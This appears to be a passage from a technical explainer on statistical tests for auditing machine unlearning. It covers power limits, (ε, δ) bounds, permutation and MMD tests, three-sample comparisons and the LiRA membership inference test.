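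The curve also limits a test's power to detect the deletion of several points. Dong and colleagues show that if the curve for changing any one record never falls below the Gaussian curve for d, the curve for changing any k records never falls below the Gaussian curve for kd. If d is at most 0.1 for every single deletion, it is at most 1 for ten deletions together. The upper limit on power at α = 0.05 then rises from 6% to 26%, which is one reason a method that finds traces of a large forget set may fail on a single point.

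### One released model and many trained models

The highest power an auditor can achieve with a single released model is Φ(d − z). Retraining more models helps the auditor learn what to expect under the null, but it does not make the released model more informative. With d = 0.5 and α = 0.05, power stays at or below 13% even if the auditor retrains a million models. At the same α, reaching 80% power with one released model requires a d of about 2.5.

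Querying the same model repeatedly does not remove this limit. More queries measure one set of weights more precisely, but the uncertainty comes from how the weights vary between training seeds.

A researcher studying an unlearning procedure can run it many times with fresh seeds, then compare the average of k unlearned models with the average of k retrained models along the direction of the shift. Here d measures the difference that remains after unlearning. Each average has 1/k of the variance of a single model, so the difference between the averages has 2/k of that variance. The shift stays the same size, so the effective signal-to-noise ratio is d·√(k/2).

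The value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 20% is 0.842. For 80% power at α = 0.05, d·√(k/2) therefore has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, which gives

k ≈ 12.4/d².

The test needs 13 models per side at d = 1, 50 at d = 0.5 and about 1,240 at d = 0.1. Using α = 0.001 instead raises the constant from 12.4 to 30.9, so d = 0.1 would require about 3,090 models per side.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients a trial needs, as *Statistical primer* explains. They usually test for a difference in either direction, which requires a larger sample. For d = 0.5, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives about 63 people per group instead of 50. In both versions, halving d quadruples the sample. Doing 1,240 training runs per side may be feasible for a small classifier but is infeasible for a large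 language model.

The formula assumes the researcher already knows the noise and the direction of the shift. If the researcher has to estimate them from the same models, k must be larger.

### When the direction of the shift is unknown

In the earlier example of a model with 10,000 independent weights, deletion shifted the average weights by d = 4 standard deviations along one direction. If the auditor knows the direction, the power at α = 0.05 is Φ(4 − 1.645), or 99%.

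An auditor who doesn't know the direction might instead use the total squared distance from the retrained average. This test divides each weight's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. For a retrained model, the sum averages 10,000 and has a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141. For an original model, the average rises by d², to 10,016. The difference is 0.11 standard deviations, so power is Φ(0.11 − 1.645), about 6%.

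The calculation holds for any number of weights p. Squared distance has an effective signal-to-noise ratio of roughly d²/√(2p), so the required d grows with the fourth root of p. With 10,000 weights, the auditor needs a d of about 19 for 80% power.

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that if the shift could point in any direction, averaging the samples and measuring the squared length of the result is close to the best possible method. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to √p/d², which *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (2022) describes as the established rate for this problem. In the example, an auditor who knew the retrained distribution but not the direction of the shift would need about 23 models from the provider for 80% power, while one who also knew the direction would get 99% power from a single model.

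Even a rough estimate of the direction therefore increases the power substantially. If the estimate is 60 degrees from the true direction (a cosine of 0.5), the effective d falls from 4 to 2 and the power falls to 64%, which is still ten times the power of the squared distance test. The estimate could come from the influence approximation or from a separate set of original and retrained models.

The auditor must estimate the direction without using the model under test. In this example, every retrained model lies about 100 standard deviations from the average of the retrained models, measured along the line from that average to the model. An auditor who chose this line after seeing the model would therefore accuse every honest provider.

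### A ceiling from (ε, δ)-indistinguishability

The power formula needs a known d and Gaussian weights. A guarantee of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability limits power without either. For a null distribution P₀ and an alternative P₁, the guarantee is that every set S of possible results satisfies

P₁(S) ≤ e^ε · P₀(S) + δ and P₀(S) ≤ e^ε · P₁(S) + δ.

Let S be the set of models for which a test rejects the null. P₀(S) is then the false positive rate, which is at most α, and P₁(S) is the power. The first inequality immediately gives

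power ≤ e^ε·α + δ.

A companion bound comes from applying the second inequality to the models for which the test keeps the null. If the false positive rate is α, their probability is 1 − α under P₀ and 1 − power under P₁, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε·(1 − power) + δ. Rearranging gives

power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α).

Both bounds hold, so the chance of detecting a trace cannot exceed the lower one. When δ = 0 and α = 0.05, the companion bound is the lower one once ε exceeds about 2.9.

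| ε, with δ = 0 | Ceiling at α = 0.05 | Ceiling at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

A guarantee with ε = 1 makes a trace very hard to detect. One with ε = 5 allows almost certain detection at α = 0.05, but still meaningfully limits detection at α = 0.001. These guarantees set only upper limits on power, and the real power may be far lower.

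Dong and colleagues, building on work by Wasserman and Zhou, show that the converse also holds. If no test can exceed these bounds on power, whichever distribution is the null, the two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. An auditor can use a test that exceeds the bounds for a claimed ε as evidence against that claim. If δ = 0, a test with 50% power at α = 0.05 implies that ε is at least ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses similar reasoning to derive a lower bound on ε from an auditor's correct guesses.

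Gaussian distributions show why the definition needs δ. Their likelihood ratio, e^(dt − d²/2), has no upper limit, so very rare values of t can be overwhelming evidence for one hypothesis. As *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, adding Gaussian noise therefore never satisfies the definition for any finite ε with δ = 0. The smallest δ that works for a given ε is

δ = Φ(−ε/d + d/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/d − d/2).

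For d = 1 and ε = 1, δ is 0.127. At α = 0.05, this pair gives a ceiling on power of 0.263, barely above the true power of 0.260. At α = 0.001, the ceiling is 0.130, but the true power is 0.018. One pair of ε and δ can therefore describe a Gaussian trade-off curve well at one significance level and badly at another. This favors guarantees that specify the whole Gaussian curve, like the one Pandey and colleagues propose for unlearning.

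### Testing many points

Suppose 50 people ask a provider to delete their records, the provider retrains without any of them, and an auditor tests each record at α = 0.05. The auditor should expect 2.5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one. The same thing happens when an auditor tests a single deleted point in 50 ways, such as once per network layer, and reports the most suspicious result.

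The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then uses α = 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. This lowers power, so a point with d = 3 would be detected 46% of the time instead of 91%.

The auditor may accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are correct. In that case, the auditor can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. To keep this rate below a level q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·q/m. It then rejects the null for the points with the i smallest p-values.

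With 50 tests and q = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015 and 0.0026, and all the later ones are above their cutoffs, the procedure flags three points. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the procedure is conservative because it allows for every null being true. Dependence between the tests is a more serious concern, because the usual proof assumes independent p-values or certain kinds of positive dependence. Using the same reference data for every point makes the p-values depend on each other. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) finds this problem in tests of whether examples were in the training data, and adjusts the p-values to address it.

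Strict levels also take many reference models unless the auditor is willing to assume a bell curve. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, test whether language models have memorized passages by comparing each passage's score with the scores of N similar passages that were not in the training data. Their p-value is

(1 + number of comparison scores at least as high)/(N + 1).

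Applying this rule to retrained models would barely change the p-value for the dog photograph, from 21/1,000 to 22/1,001. But the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so the auditor needs at least 19 retrained models to reject at α = 0.05 and at least 999 at α = 0.001. Cooper and colleagues also warn that controlling the false positive rate for each passage does not by itself control the errors across many passages.

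### Choosing α before seeing the data

The false positive rate is how often a rule, used repeatedly, finds a trace when there is none, so the auditor has to choose α before seeing the result. An auditor who plans to use α = 0.01 but is willing to relax it to 0.05 after getting a p-value of 0.03 has a 5% risk of making a false accusation from the start. An auditor who always set α just above the p-value would accuse every provider.

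Choosing a stricter significance level after seeing the p-value also causes trouble. For example, an analyst whose test at α = 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.001 might report a rejection "at the 0.001 level" and act on it more drastically. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives the example of a vaccination policy. Officials can vaccinate no one, people over 60, people over 40, or everyone, with losses of 0, 20, 100 and 500 units if the vaccine does not work. They want an average loss of at most 1 unit in that case, so they take the most drastic action for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1. Their average loss is instead 2.6 units, and adding more actions can make it grow without limit.

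A regulator who issued a warning at p ≤ 0.05, a fine at p ≤ 0.01 and a ban at p ≤ 0.002 would have the same problem if the penalties rose in those proportions.

Grünwald recommends e-values for decisions like these. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 when the null is true. Under the null, it is 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so rejecting at that threshold gives α = 0.05. Unlike p-values, e-values keep the average loss within its limit even if people choose the possible actions after seeing the data. An auditor can also look at one result, decide whether to test another model, and multiply the e-values together.

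The likelihood ratio is itself an e-value, so the power lost to this flexibility can be calculated in the Gaussian case. With d = 3, a test that rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 has 69% power, compared with 91% for the ordinary test at α = 0.05. With d = 2, the powers are 31% and 64%. An auditor who can commit to α in advance will therefore detect more traces with the ordinary test.

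## Comparing samples of unlearned and retrained models

The formula for the best possible power assumes that both distributions are Gaussian and known. A researcher evaluating an unlearning procedure usually knows neither distribution and has only a set of unlearned models and a set of retrained models. A two-sample test can compare the two sets without assuming that the distributions have a particular shape.

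### A permutation test, step by step

The researcher runs the unlearning procedure many times, starting each run from a new original model, and produces a similar number of retrained models. The researcher then reduces each model to a short vector, such as its scores for every possible label of the deleted picture. The test statistic measures the distance between the two groups of vectors.

Even two groups from the same distribution will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the researcher pools the vectors, randomly reassigns the labels "unlearned" and "retrained", and recalculates the distance. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that each shuffle acts like a draw from the distribution of distances under the null hypothesis. After many shuffles, the researcher rejects the null if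 the real distance exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the shuffled distances. With α = 0.05, the real distance must exceed at least 95% of the shuffled distances.

For example, suppose four retrained models give the deleted photograph's label probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and four unlearned models give 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The averages differ by 0.20. There are 70 ways to split the eight values into two labeled groups of four, and only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped produce a gap this large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and the researcher rejects the null at α = 0.05. With three models per group there are only 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

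### Why shuffling limits false alarms

If unlearning matches retraining exactly and every model comes from an independent run, all 70 ways of assigning the labels to the eight values are equally likely, so the actual assignment has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. This argument holds for any number of models and any distribution. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) describes this control of false positives at any sample size as the distinctive strength of permutation tests.

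The argument relies on exchangeability, which means reordering the models does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

With thousands of models, nobody can try every reordering, so researchers use a random selection. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that the false alarm rate stays at or below α under two further conditions. First, the reorderings must come from a set that forms a mathematical group, which means that undoing a reordering or applying two in a row gives another one in the set. The set of all reorderings qualifies, but a set of "balanced" reorderings, which put equal numbers of models from each original sample into each new sample, does not and can produce too many false alarms.

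Second, the researcher must count the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. Suppose they test 50 deleted points at α = 0.001 each, using 99 shuffles per test. Under the null, there is about a 1% chance that the real distance exceeds all 99 shuffled distances. Leaving out the real arrangement would make the p-value zero in those cases, so false alarms would be ten times as common as intended. Counting it makes the smallest possible p-value 0.01, so the researcher needs at least 999 shuffles to reject at α = 0.001. Extra shuffles take little compute because they require no more training.

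The null hypothesis depends on what the researcher shuffles. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps the models and their outputs fixed and shuffles which data points count as deleted. This tests whether the deleted points stand out from comparison points in those particular models, not whether two distributions of models match. The approach is hard to justify for a single deleted point, because an unusual photograph might stand out even in a model that never trained on it.

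### Why the test needs several training seeds

Researchers often train one original model and run an unlearning procedure on it many times, changing only the random seed used for unlearning. The resulting models share a starting point, so they are not independent draws from the distribution of unlearned models. A permutation test that shuffles them together with independently retrained models is therefore invalid.

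If a researcher trains I original models and runs unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

σ²(training)/I + σ²(unlearning)/(I·J).

The first term is the variation caused by the training seed, and more unlearning runs per original model do nothing to reduce it.

Researchers trained 75 image classifiers and ran several unlearning methods ten times on each to measure how much the results vary with the training seed and the unlearning seed. In one set of experiments, they deleted whole subclasses of images, a much larger change than deleting one point, and measured accuracy on test images from the deleted subclass. For selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights most important to the deleted data, the training seed contributed a variance of 6.2 squared percentage points and the unlearning seed 0.7. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one original model would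 therefore leave a variance of about 6.2, while averaging one run from each of ten original models would leave 0.7.

For another method, which retrains the model on random labels for the deleted data, the unlearning seed contributed more variance than the training seed (43.4 compared with 7.2). Even so, unlearning ten original models once each gave a lower variance than unlearning one original model ten times (5.1 compared with 11.5). Some methods involve no randomness, so running one ten times on the same original model gives only one observation. Several unlearning runs per original model can still be worthwhile, because training an original model takes much more compute than unlearning. In these experiments, the most efficient designs used between one and five runs per original model.

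Ignoring the training seed can cause many false positives. Suppose unlearned and retrained models have exactly the same normal distribution, and the training seed accounts for 90% of the variance among unlearned models. If a researcher compares ten unlearned models from a single original with ten independently retrained models at α = 0.05, the test will reject the null hypothesis about half the time, because it detects the effect of the particular original model used.

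### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing averages was enough for the small example, but deletion can also change the spread or shape of a distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect these changes as well. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ.

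If x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over random draws. When the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case.

In the earlier example of two distributions with equal means but standard deviations of 1 and 2, setting γ² = 2 gives an average similarity of 0.58 within the first group, 0.33 within the second and 0.41 between the groups. MMD² is about 0.09, so it shows the difference between the distributions even though d is zero.

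MMD is best at detecting broad differences. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) gives the example of a person's data causing a model to produce one specific, unusual output only in response to an exact prompt. MMD could easily miss this, because the two distributions would be the same almost everywhere. The bandwidth, γ, also matters. If it is too small, hardly any two vectors count as similar, and if it is too large, fine differences disappear. Researchers often set γ to the median distance between vectors, but Reddi and colleagues found cases where larger values worked better.

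### Why researchers rarely test full weight vectors

A permutation test on full weight vectors would still control false alarms, but it would usually have very little power. Reddi and colleagues showed this for MMD using two Gaussian distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate. As they added coordinates that did not differ, the MMD test steadily lost power. The best possible test would have lost none, because the KL divergence between the distributions stayed constant.

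A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can lose power as the number of coordinates grows. Researchers had believed otherwise partly because the error in estimating MMD does not grow with that number, but this doesn't make it easier to tell whether the true MMD is zero. Earlier simulations had also shifted every coordinate, so each new one added evidence of a difference. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) shows that power depends on how the number of samples compares with the number of coordinates, and on whether the distributions differ in their means, variances or finer features. In some combinations the test does no better than rejecting at random.

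Suppose there are 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models, d is 0.3, and the noise is independent and known. If ten numbers per model contain the whole shift, a test based on the squared distance between the group averages has about 93% power at α = 0.05. Power falls to about 7% if the test has to use 10,000 weights per model to capture the same shift.

Comparing the models on a short vector of outputs avoids both this loss of power and the arbitrary ordering of hidden units, but it may miss the trace. A test on ten outputs can't detect an effect on an eleventh, so a failure to reject the null applies only to the outputs the researcher chose.

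### The hockey-stick divergence

MMD measures any difference between distributions, but (ε, δ)-indistinguishability allows small ones. The hockey-stick divergence corresponds directly to that definition. For distributions P and Q, it is the largest value of

P(S) − e^ε · Q(S)

over all sets S of possible results. It is zero if no result is more than e^ε times as probable under P as under Q. Otherwise, it equals the smallest δ that satisfies this half of the definition. The name comes from the graph of max(t − e^ε, 0), which is flat at first and then rises in a straight line.

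Allowing a small ε makes a weak trace much harder to find. For two Gaussians with d = 0.1, the divergence falls from about 0.040 at ε = 0 to about 0.009 at ε = 0.1.

Ribero and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the divergence is zero in both directions. At ε = 0, this means that the two distributions are identical, so shuffling the labels controls false alarms. At ε = 0.1, the distributions can differ and still satisfy the null. If they differ, the models are not exchangeable, and the usual argument no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. Hemerik and Goeman point out more generally that null hypotheses covering many distributions usually lack the invariance that permutation tests require.

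### Estimating the likelihood ratio from samples

The hockey-stick divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which also includes the KL divergence. Each is an average of some function f of the likelihood ratio,

D(P‖Q) = E[f(r(y))],

where r = P/Q and y is drawn from Q. Researchers cannot calculate r for trained models, so Ribero and colleagues estimate it from one part of each sample and use the rest to estimate the divergence. For the hockey-stick divergence, they take the fraction of the remaining models from P whose estimated ratio is at least e^ε, then subtract e^ε times the same fraction for Q.

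With a finite sample, the estimated ratio can fluctuate widely. Regularization reduces this by penalizing functions that are not smooth, but it makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. Ribero and colleagues try five bandwidths and six regularization strengths, then combine the results into one statistic that mostly reflects the largest result. They repeat the full calculation for every shuffle, so trying many settings does not increase the false alarm rate.

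They prove that the test reaches a power of at least 1 − β if the true divergence is larger than a constant times

(N^(−(θ−1)/(2(θ+1))) + M^(−1/2)) · √ln(1/min(α, β)).

N is the number of samples per side used to estimate the ratio, M is the number used to estimate the divergence, and θ describes how smoothly the distributions differ, with values above 1 and up to 2. The test reliably finds differences above a threshold that falls as the researcher trains more models. The threshold can fall very slowly, because even at θ = 2 the first term shrinks with the sixth root of N, and halving that term takes 64 times as many models. The constant is unknown, so the theorem doesn't give the number of models needed for a particular deletion. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test may detect smaller differences in practice.

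No single divergence is best at detecting every kind of difference between samples. Ribero and colleagues compared several on a physics benchmark that adds a bump to a smooth energy spectrum, using 5,000 samples from each distribution. For a small, narrow bump, MMD detected the difference 3% of the time, while KALE, a regularized version of the KL divergence, detected it 33% of the time. For a much larger and wider bump, MMD detected the difference 62% of the time and KALE 32%.

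### Ten forgotten pictures

In their experiment with ten forgotten pictures, Ribero and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, and a network with two convolutional layers followed by two dense layers.

They tested four approximate methods: fine-tuning, which continues training on the remaining data; pruning, which removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set; selective synaptic dampening; and random labeling. They also tested models retrained from scratch without the ten pictures, but with half as many passes through the data or with a batch size of 256 instead of 128.

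For each distribution, they generated 5,000 models and split them into ten groups of 500 to repeat every test ten times at α = 0.05. Each model contributed ten numbers rather than its full weight vector. The paper does not identify these numbers, but they are probably the classifier's scores, since it produces one for each of the ten categories.

At ε = 0, the tests based on MMD, the hockey-stick divergence and DrMMD rejected every method in every repetition, including both kinds of honest retraining. DrMMD is a version of MMD that gives more weight to directions with little variation. The KALE test rejected far less often. Ribero and colleagues suggest that KALE may be hard to calculate in ten dimensions, or that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio may be unstable here.

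The last column of the table shows a different test, which compares each model's distance to the retrained and original models.

| Method | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labeling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining with half the steps | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
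| Retraining with a larger batch size | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Each value is the fraction of the ten repetitions in which the test rejected the method. With so few repetitions, an observed rate of 0.4 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.12 to 0.74, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining with a larger batch size was easier to detect than pruning.

The tests correctly reject honestly retrained models, because those models do have a different distribution. A rejection is therefore not enough to conclude that a trace of the deleted data remains.

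### Which retrained models to compare with

One solution is to retrain with exactly the settings that produced the original models, if the auditor can get them. Ribero and colleagues list models retrained this way among their methods but report no results for them. Those results would have been a useful check, because a valid test at ε = 0 should reject these models no more than about 5% of the time. *RULER* (2026), which compares how models represent data internally, includes a similar check. One of its scores should be zero when unlearning matches retraining, and its experiments confirm that pairs of independently retrained models can score zero.

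*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that no single retrained model is a gold standard, because each depends on one training recipe and other recipes may be equally valid. To cover all of these recipes, Ribero and colleagues suggest the null hypothesis that the unlearned models have the same distribution as models from some way of retraining without the forget set. They describe a practical test as an open problem. The hypothesis might also be too easy to satisfy if "some way of retraining" included every conceivable algorithm, since a contrived one could produce almost any distribution of weights. A usable version would have to limit which algorithms count.

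The order of training matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, changing only the position of one of them, a set of safety responses. They then used the same methods to unlearn that whole dataset. The other three datasets were always in the same order, so after unlearning, all four versions should match the same retrained model.

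Yu and colleagues found that models trained on the same data in different orders behaved very differently during unlearning. In one of the smallest models, gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the deleted responses less likely, lowered the average log-probability of those responses by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by only 0.2 when it had come last. For a simplified linear model, they also prove that if two models saw the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model.

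Yu and colleagues' result applies to models trained in stages and to methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They explicitly exclude methods that use the remaining data or prepare for deletion during training. Their result is therefore narrower than Ribero's description of recent work as showing that a model can never perfectly forget data by adjusting its current weights, unless it retraces its original training. They also deleted a whole dataset, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for a single point.

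### Nearer to the retrained or the original models

Ribero and colleagues' solution is a three-sample test, which compares unlearned models with both retrained and original ones. They adapted it from a test that Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) used in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* to determine which of two image generators produced pictures closer to real ones.

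In terms of MMD, the test's null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original).

The researcher estimates both squared distances, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by the standard error of the difference. If the result is z, the p-value is Φ(−z). The standard error has to account for both distances using the same unlearned models. Bounliphone and colleagues found that reusing this sample gives more power than splitting it in two.

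As the table shows, random labeling passed this test, as did both kinds of genuine retraining. Ribero cautions against using the results to rank the unlearning methods, because the team used simplified versions of them.

Comparing averages is the easiest way to see why honest retraining passes. Let a be the fraction of the shift that unlearning removes, so that a = 0 for the original models and a = 1 for the retrained ones. Let b be how far unlearning moves the models in other directions, measured in units of the original shift. The squared distance to the retrained average is (1 − a)² + b², and the squared distance to the original average is a² + b². The b² terms cancel, so the unlearned models are closer to the retrained ones whenever a is above one half. A different batch size may change b a lot without moving a below one half.

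This also means a procedure can pass while leaving a substantial trace. If d was originally 3 and unlearning removes 60% of the shift, the remaining d is 1.2. The best test on a single model would still detect this 33% of the time at α = 0.05. Unlearning can also overshoot. If it moves the models twice as far as it should (a = 2), they are closer to the retrained average than to the original one, but as easy to distinguish from retrained models as the originals were. A test in the right direction would detect them 91% of the time. Training a model to give wrong answers on a deleted photograph could have this effect.

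One of the scores in *RULER* measures whether unlearning moved the model's representation of the deleted data closer to the retrained model's. In the same simplified picture, this requires (1 − a)² + b² to be less than 1. A procedure that removes 10% of the shift and changes nothing else would meet this condition but fail the three-sample test. One that removes 60% but moves the model a long way in other directions would do the opposite.

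### The relative test with one deleted point

If the deleted point had little influence, a provider that did nothing could easily pass the three-sample test. Suppose d is 0.1 and a researcher has 500 original, 500 retrained and 500 supposedly unlearned models, which are in fact more original models. Even if the researcher knew the direction of the shift, a test of whether the supposedly unlearned models were more than halfway from the original to the retrained ones would detect the failure only 23% of the time at α = 0.05. For 80% power, the researcher would need about 37/d² models of each kind, or 3,700. That is three times as many per group as a two-sample test needs, because the difference to detect is only half the shift and the researcher has to estimate the halfway point.

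The p-value is also least reliable in this situation. Bounliphone and colleagues' formula relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that the unlearned distribution differs from both others. If it matches only one of them, the distance to the other can still dominate the calculation. If all three nearly coincide, both estimated distances are mostly noise and the approximation can fail.

The ten-picture experiment leaves this possibility open, because Ribero and colleagues do not report a test that directly compares the original and retrained models. At ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test rejected pruning and selective synaptic dampening in only one repetition out of ten, even though the three-sample test placed both closer to the original models than to the retrained ones every time. One explanation is that deleting ten pictures changed the models so little that the unlearned models could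 be closer to the original ones and still almost match the retrained ones.

If the null hypothesis were reversed, a provider that did nothing would rarely pass, but a provider that retrained honestly would also rarely pass when the deleted point had very little influence.

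## Testing one deleted example through the model's outputs

An auditor checking one deletion usually has a single model from the provider, whereas a researcher who can run an unlearning procedure hundreds of times can compare whole samples of models. The auditor usually runs the provider's model on the deleted point, reduces its output to one number, and compares this number with results from models the auditor has trained with and without the point.

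Testing for one deleted example through the model's outputs is a form of membership inference, which means using a model to decide whether a given example was in its training data. The tests come from privacy research, where people call them attacks.

### One number instead of all the weights

The most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio of the weights, but nobody can calculate that for a large network. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the weights with the model's loss on the example being tested. Anyone who can query the model and see its probabilities can calculate this loss.

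In principle, the auditor can only lose power by doing this, because every test on outputs is also a test on weights.

An auditor may gain a lot of power by testing only the model's loss on the deleted point. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights and d = 4, an auditor who didn't know the direction of the shift had only 6% power at α = 0.05. If the loss preserved half of the signal, so that d = 2, a test on the loss alone would have 64% power.

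The Boltzmann distribution from the section on noise suggests why this loss is such a good choice. There, the probability of ending training at weights θ is proportional to e^(−βJ(θ)). Deleting x removes L(x, θ)/n from J, so the likelihood ratio between original and retrained models is

p₁(θ)/p₀(θ) = C · e^(−βL(x, θ)/n),

where C does not depend on θ. The weights affect the ratio only through the loss on x. In this simplified model, a test on that single number is exactly as powerful as the best test on all the weights.

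Real training doesn't follow this distribution exactly, but experiments give similar results. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), attacks that use only outputs are nearly as effective as those that also use the weights, because the final loss on an example is the strongest single predictor of membership.

The argument covers original and retrained models but not unlearned ones, because an unlearning procedure can push the loss on x to any value while leaving other effects of x in the weights.

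### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) estimates the two score distributions separately for each example. The dog photograph from the first section shows how it works.

The auditor first trains many reference models, half with the photograph and half without it. Each model assigns the label "dog" some probability p, which the auditor converts to a score,

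φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This conversion, called logit scaling, is useful because the probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, and both they and the losses are far from Gaussian. Carlini and colleagues found that the scaled scores are approximately Gaussian.

Next, the auditor fits a Gaussian to each group of scores. Suppose the mean score is 0.55 for models trained without the photograph and 1.55 for models trained with it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio d is then 1.

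The provider's model gives the photograph a probability of 0.93, which is a score of 2.59. This score is 4.6 times as probable under the Gaussian for models trained with the photograph as under the Gaussian for models trained without it.

The auditor sets the threshold for the likelihood ratio using the models trained without the photograph. Only 5% of such models should score above 0.55 + 1.645 = 2.195, where the likelihood ratio is 3.1. The observed ratio of 4.6 exceeds this, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis of retraining at α = 0.05. At α = 0.001 the threshold ratio is 13.3, and the auditor cannot reject it.

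LiRA also has an "offline" version, which takes less computation and uses only models trained without the example. The auditor calculates how often such a model would score at least 2.59, which gives a p-value of 0.021. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version detected at most 20% fewer members than the best full version with the same number of models.

Training separate reference models for every example would take a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues instead trained 256 models on random halves of a dataset, so that each example was in the training data of 128 models and absent from the other 128. An auditor can then use the same models to test every example. But both the seed and the rest of the training data vary between models, which adds noise that an auditor who knew the remaining data could avoid.

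Fitting a Gaussian allows a strict α without thousands of models, but the threshold then depends on the curve's tail, where the auditor may have no data. Errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation also raise the false positive rate. If the scores are perfectly Gaussian, a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate gives about 0.8% with ten retrained models and about 0.13% with 128.

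### Why average accuracy hides exposed examples

Researchers often report an attack's accuracy on a balanced mixture of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show the problem with this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. The first classifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone.

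A real attack can have the same problem. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, an attack that applied one loss threshold to all pictures was about 60% accurate. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Many pictures are easy, so a model gives them a low loss whether or not it trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate (the test's power) at a low false positive rate. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the single-threshold attack identified almost none. The two attacks' average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%.

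The 8.4% detection rate is an average over pictures, so it could come from a few that the attack nearly always detects and many that it nearly always misses. The false positive rate is also an average, because the evaluation uses one likelihood-ratio threshold for all pictures. To test a single deleted point, the auditor needs a threshold based on that point's own scores and should estimate the test's power for that point from many models.

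### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

Standard membership inference tests the null hypothesis that an example was not in the training data (*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, 2026) against the alternative that the model trained on it. To evaluate an unlearning procedure, researchers change the alternative to be that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it.

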